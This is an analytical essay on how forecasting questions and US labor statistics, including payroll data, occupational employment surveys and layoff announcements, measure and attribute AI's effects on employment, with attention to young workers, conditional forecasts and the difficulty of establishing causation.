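The best evidence of trouble for young workers comes from payroll records. In *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked headcounts by age within occupations, using monthly records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP through September 2025. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022, and the results for customer service were similar. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds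 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Large job losses among young workers can barely change an occupation's total employment. If a tenth of developers are under 26, a 20% fall in their employment lowers the total by 2%, which modest hiring of older developers would offset. The Metaculus occupation questions resolve on total employment, so they could miss such displacement entirely.

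Data on whole occupations are less worrying, at least up to 2024. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, combined OEWS data with two older ratings. One is Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimate of how likely each occupation was to be automated. The other is an "AI applicability" score by Tomlinson and colleagues, based on how much of an occupation's work people did successfully with Microsoft's Copilot in 200,000 conversations from 2024.

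Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4.05%, to 8.62 million, in the 38 occupations with the highest applicability scores and fell by 1.3% in the 35 with the lowest. Wages rose by more than 20% in both groups. On Frey and Osborne's older measure, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

Those last averages count every occupation equally, so even a small one can shift them noticeably. Employment of people who work as models rose 131%, and without them the high-risk average falls from −3% to about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. Employment fell 51% for telemarketers and 47% for switchboard operators, but both jobs had been easy to automate long before chatbots.

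A bigger problem is that the period starts before the pandemic, and half of the survey panels behind the May 2024 estimates predate ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The result therefore mostly shows how these occupations fared through the pandemic. In the last year of data, the pattern reversed. Employment fell from 8.66 million to 8.62 million in the high-applicability group and grew by 2.38% in the low-applicability group.

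One year of small changes is weak evidence, but the next year's data show a decline in customer service representatives, who make up nearly a third of the high-applicability group. Their number fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to BLS data reported by Gizmodo. That loss equals 1.5% of the group's 2024 employment. Creative occupations had shown no such drop a year earlier. In a Manifold user's tally of OEWS counts, copied by Mantic, graphic designers rose from 212,720 in May 2023 to 214,260 in May 2024 and interior designers from 67,760 to 69,580, while writers and authors fell from 49,450 to 47,800.

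The Chicago Fed data also give a rough idea of how unusual the Labor Hub's forecasts are. Among the 36 high-applicability occupations that Broady and colleagues list individually, the median change in employment over the five years was a fall of about 2%, and the middle half ranged from roughly −11% to +8%. The Labor Hub's 2030 medians for designers and financial specialists are only slightly worse than that median, and their ranges are not much wider. Many of the 36 occupations are tiny, such as historians, and their employment varies more than that of a group of three million. Still, a 5% fall in designers by 2030 would be unremarkable even without AI, while a 22% fall in developers would be much harder to attribute to ordinary variation.

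Another approach is to look at all occupations at once. Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), measured how far the occupational mix had moved since November 2022, and as Metaculus summarizes their work, they did not yet see strong signals of an AI effect. The usual formula adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

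change in mix = ½ × Σ |share now − share in November 2022|.

If an economy with two equally large occupations shifts to a 60–40 split, the mix has changed by 10%. At least 10% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old split.

Metaculus based a Labor Hub question on the Yale measure. On 5 December 2026 the median forecasts were 8.67% for 2027, from 29 forecasters, and 12.71% for 2030, from 27, down from 9.5% and 14.19% in June. The December medians imply that the measure will rise by about two points a year up to 2027 and 1.3 points a year after that, so these forecasters don't seem to expect AI to speed up the reshuffling of jobs before 2030. Some of the slowdown may come from the measure itself, because sampling noise inflates even the early readings and later shifts can undo earlier ones.

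The measure is also not very sensitive to AI's effects. Software developers hold about 1.1% of the jobs in OEWS, so the 6.65% fall that the crowd expects by 2030 would change the measure by less than 0.1 points out of nearly 13. It wouldn't change at all if employers replaced junior developers with the same number of senior ones.

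## How the questions dealt with AI as a cause

BLS figures show how many people have jobs, but not why that number changed. Metaculus users and others have dealt with this in several ways, from omitting the cause to asking what would happen if AI stopped improving.

### Leaving the cause out

Metaculus's question on whether the employment–population ratio will fall below its pandemic low counts every lost job, "due to AI or otherwise". Anyone can resolve such a question from a BLS table without estimating what employment would have been in the absence of AI, but a Yes would not show whether AI caused the decline.

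Metaculus' *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2023?* resolved Yes after the pandemic struck. The community forecast, drawn from 155 forecasters, earned a Baseline score of −56.7, about what a constant forecast of 34% would have earned. Someone who had said 80% throughout because they wrongly expected mass automation by then would have scored +68, while someone who had said 10% because they correctly judged that it was years away would have scored −232.

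The newer question on 10% unemployment before 2031 has the same problem. Its forecast stood at 50% in June 2026, while the historical record suggests a chance of about one in six without any help from AI. If AI and ordinary crises strike independently, the chance a that AI alone pushes unemployment to 10% follows from

0.5 = 1 − (5/6) × (1 − a), so a = 0.4.

Even on these assumptions, if the question resolved Yes, there would be a one-in-three chance that an ordinary crisis would have been enough without AI. A recession and AI could also each add a few percentage points to unemployment, with neither pushing it to 10% alone.

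### Extreme thresholds and exposed jobs

One remedy is to ask about an event so extreme that hardly anything but AI could cause it, such as an employment–population ratio below 30%. A threshold of 50% is not extreme enough, because it is only 1.3 points below the pandemic low, and a somewhat worse pandemic could push the ratio that low.

Only very large job losses would meet these thresholds. From the October 2026 ratio of 59.3%, employment would have to fall by about 26 million for the ratio to reach 50% and by about 81 million for it to reach 30%. Both questions would still resolve No if AI eliminated 20 million jobs.

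The question on "AI-automatable jobs" and parts of the Labor Hub count jobs in occupations that AI seems likely to affect. This approach picks up smaller changes, but someone has to choose the occupations in advance, and other forces affect them too. In the *Challenger Report* (2026), for example, Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas blamed technology companies' 2025 job losses on both the rush into AI and years of over-hiring.

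Subtracting the Labor Hub's forecast for all workers from its forecast for software developers only partly separates AI from other causes. It removes the effect of a recession that hits everyone equally, but not the effect of higher interest rates that hit software companies hardest. Exposure to AI can also be a misleading guide to what caused a fall in employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a drop in early-career employment in Denmark similar to the American one, but the drop was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted generative AI.

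Metaculus also has a question on whether employment in finance or professional services (industry codes 52 and 54) will fall by more than 1% in any month from 2025 to 2029. In June 2026, 11 forecasters gave this a 48% chance. A banking crisis could cause such a fall as easily as AI could.

### Asking about replacement directly

Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) specifies AI as the cause. It covers workers who will have been replaced in 2030 by AI systems "performing end-to-end labor", meaning that AI does the whole job and not just some of its tasks. The question came out of the Threshold 2030 conference, where experts worked through the economic effects of three levels of AI capability, according to *Conference report Threshold 2030*.

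The question has two versions. One has closed to new forecasts, with a median of 9.75% from 15 people and an interquartile range of 4.28% to 19.87%. The other is open until the end of 2029, and its median in July 2025 was 14.1%, from 22 people.

Metaculus would probably struggle to resolve either question objectively, because BLS publishes no count of workers replaced by AI and the title leaves the main terms undefined. Suppose a company gives its 100 support agents AI tools, and 80 of them can then handle all the calls. Twenty people lose their jobs, but AI does nobody's job from start to finish. Another company might have AI handle half of its calls unaided and keep all its agents, because customers now call twice as often. Metaculus' *What % of the current number of human jobs will AI systems*, a reworded question that had not yet opened, is about the work AI performs and not the people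 it replaces, so the second company would count even though it has replaced no one.

The replacement forecast also isn't a forecast of unemployment. Its 9.75% median equals about 16 million of 2025's workers, while the Labor Hub's median implies only about 1.5 million fewer jobs in 2030. Both forecasts could be right if most of the replaced workers find other jobs.

*Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has an explicit rule about cause. According to a copy of the question on a Mantic site, it resolves Yes only if AI is directly responsible for at least 3 percentage points of the unemployment rate, by raising workers' productivity or taking over their jobs. A spike with another cause also counts if the jobs don't come back because AI has taken them over. The author promises to rely on "sober economic analysis"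 and to wait at least six months after a spike for better data.

This rule would have excluded the 2020 spike in unemployment, which a question that ignores causes cannot do. But it depends on one person's estimate of what unemployment would have been without AI, so traders have to predict the author's judgment as well as the economy. If unemployment reached 10.5%, one economist might attribute 3.5 points to AI and another 2.5, and the choice between them would decide how the question resolved. The rule is also awkward to apply if a collapse in AI investment caused a recession, because AI would then have caused unemployment without replacing any workers.

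### Employers' stated reasons

Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons employers give when they announce job cuts, rather than estimating the cause itself. It began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

| Period | Cuts that employers blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

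The 2026 total for AI job cuts comes from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026), and the total for all cuts comes from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

The AI share rose partly because other cuts fell. In 2025 employers attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government. Without them, AI's share that year would have been 6.0%. Still, employers attributed 160% more cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

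The monthly figures vary far too much to track the replacement of workers. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can account for these swings. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and cited AI as one reason. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 that month from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, the November count includes job losses that will take years to happen or may never happen.

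Oxford Economics, a research firm, doubts the reasons companies give for layoffs. In a January 2026 report, described in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it suspected some firms of using AI to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work, not that it already does.

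Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, and generally it wasn't. That is a reasonable argument against mass replacement, but it can't show whether the stated reasons are false. Even if AI had fully replaced all 142,393 workers in the 2026 count with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1%, which is too little to detect in the productivity statistics.

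The count could also be too low. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that layoff announcements leave out hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never post and teams that shrink as people leave. If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer graduates, the count will miss most of the effect. Some AI cuts may also be counted under other categories. Challenger put 20,219 cuts in 2025 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", and adding them would raise that year's AI total by 37%.

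Goldman Sachs economists instead estimated the net effect, which Lichtenberg reported as about 11,000 jobs lost a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026. The Challenger count averaged about 12,900 cuts a month from January to November. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the Goldman figure is a modeled net loss and the Challenger figure counts announced cuts without subtracting jobs gained. Both are small compared with the 1.5 to 1.8 million US workers who, by Oxford's figures, lose their jobs in a typical month. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that she did not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labor data.

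None of the Labor Hub's questions uses the Challenger count. Metaculus has other questions about layoffs, but their titles don't name a cause. Anastasia (2023) asked for the total by 25 April in *How many tech employees will be laid off in 2023*. The 92 forecasters expected 173,000, and the result was more than 175,000. Forecasting ran for a week in mid-April, so most of the layoffs had already happened. AI can have played only a small part, because employers in all industries blamed it for fewer than 17,000 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined. Metaculus' *Before October 1, 2024, will Tech Crunch report new layoffs at Meta* resolved No, which is also little evidence about AI's effect on layoffs.

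The most extreme layoff question is whether employers will lay off 20 million Americans from private-sector jobs in any quarter before 2030. The forecast was 7% in November 2025 and 16% in June 2026, when 33 people had taken part. Based on Oxford's monthly figures, 20 million is about four times the normal number of job losses in a quarter. A sudden shock could cause that many, but AI could displace 20 million people over five years, at a million a quarter, without layoffs coming close to the threshold in any quarter.

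### Assuming that AI stalls

The Labor Hub's main questions don't mention AI either, but Metaculus added two conditional versions of its total-employment question to find out how much of the expected decline is due to AI. One assumes that AI's benchmark scores stagnate, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. The other assumes positive growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), to set aside the risk of a recession. These were Metaculus's medians on 5 December 2026, relative to employment in 2025:

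| | 2030 | Forecasters | 2035 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | −0.94% | 42 | −2.24% | 61 |
| AI stagnation | +0.86% | 36 | +0.69% | 48 |
| Positive GDP growth | −0.41% | 31 | −1.18% | 41 |

Subtracting the stagnation forecasts from the unconditional ones gives an implied AI effect of −1.8 points in 2030 and −2.9 points in 2035, or about 3 million and 5 million jobs. The direction makes sense, but the sizes are not causal estimates.

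One problem with subtracting the stagnation forecast from the unconditional forecast is that different people made them. For example, two forecasters might both think AI progress will make no difference to employment, but one expects a 1% rise and answers only the stagnation question, while the other expects a 2% fall and answers only the unconditional question. The subtraction would then give an AI effect of −3 percentage points, even though both forecasters expect no effect. Metaculus recognizes this problem and plans to compare forecasts within one group, probably its Pro Forecasters.

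A stall in AI might also follow a war that cut off the supply of chips, or a collapse in investment, and either would reduce employment. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment exposed to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction, and many of those jobs might disappear if AI stalled. Forecasters who account for these job losses will predict lower employment under stagnation, which makes AI progress look less harmful by comparison. Others may ignore them. One Pro Forecaster treated the condition as a stall with "all else somehow being equal (never mind how)", which is closer to the causal question Metaculus wants to answer.

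The unconditional forecast also already includes some chance of stagnation. If s is that chance, then for averages

overall − stagnation = (1 − s) × (continued progress − stagnation).

If the probability of stagnation (s) is 20%, a 2.9-point gap between the overall and stagnation forecasts means a 3.7-point gap between the continued-progress and stagnation forecasts. Medians don't follow this rule exactly, but subtracting the stagnation forecast from the overall forecast will tend to understate the effect forecasters expect from continued progress. The subtraction also leaves out the effects of existing AI, because companies would keep adopting 2026-level systems even if nothing better came along.

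Most of the difference is at the pessimistic end of the forecasts, a pattern the medians don't show. For 2035, the 25th percentile is −11.34% without a condition and −5.16% under stagnation, a gap of about six points. The 75th percentiles, +4.54% and +6%, are only about 1.5 points apart. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that further AI progress mostly adds to the risk of very large job losses and has less effect on the optimistic end.

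The GDP condition is harder to interpret. Metaculus says it shows employment when the economy is not in an output downturn. If the chance of a downturn in 2035 were 15% and both forecasts were averages, they would be consistent only if employment in a downturn were about 8% below its 2025 level. That would be a severe slump, so part of the gap may again exist because different forecasters answered the two questions. The condition also affects what forecasters should expect from AI, because if AI raises output while reducing employment, rapid AI progress is more likely in scenarios where GDP grows.

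### The BLS projection as a baseline

Metaculus also attributes the decline to AI by comparing its forecast with the 3% job growth that BLS projects, which it treats as a "no-AI or limited-AI scenario". Because BLS allows for an aging population, Metaculus reasonably argues that aging is unlikely to explain why its own forecast is so much lower.

But BLS analysts have built expected effects of AI into the projections for some occupations, such as insurance claims adjusters, so the overall projection is better described as "limited-AI" than as free of AI.

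The stagnation forecast is a bigger problem for this argument. The Labor Hub's median for 2035 is about 5.2 points below the BLS projection. Even if AI stagnates, forecasters expect growth of only 0.69%, which is 2.3 points below BLS, so more than two-fifths of the gap remains. The spread of existing AI, recession risk or different assumptions about immigration could explain some of that remainder. Metaculus also quotes Pro Forecasters who name AI as their main reason for expecting job losses. Their comments are good evidence of what those forecasters had in mind, but they are only five people in a crowd of about sixty.

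### The same people in every scenario

The March 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues avoids the problem of different crowds because the same respondents made both the unconditional and the conditional forecasts. They first forecast the economy without any condition, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave a probability for each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely employers use it, so respondents had to judge how much regulation or slow adoption would delay the effects.

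The experts expected labor-force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* attributes roughly half of that decline to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. When not asked to assume rapid progress, the experts expected much less change.

When the same people forecast every scenario, the differences between their forecasts better reflect what they believe about AI. Those beliefs may still be wrong, and no one will be able to score them properly because at most one of the scenarios will happen. The survey also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Most of their disagreement about jobs would therefore remain even if they agreed on how capable AI will be in 2030.
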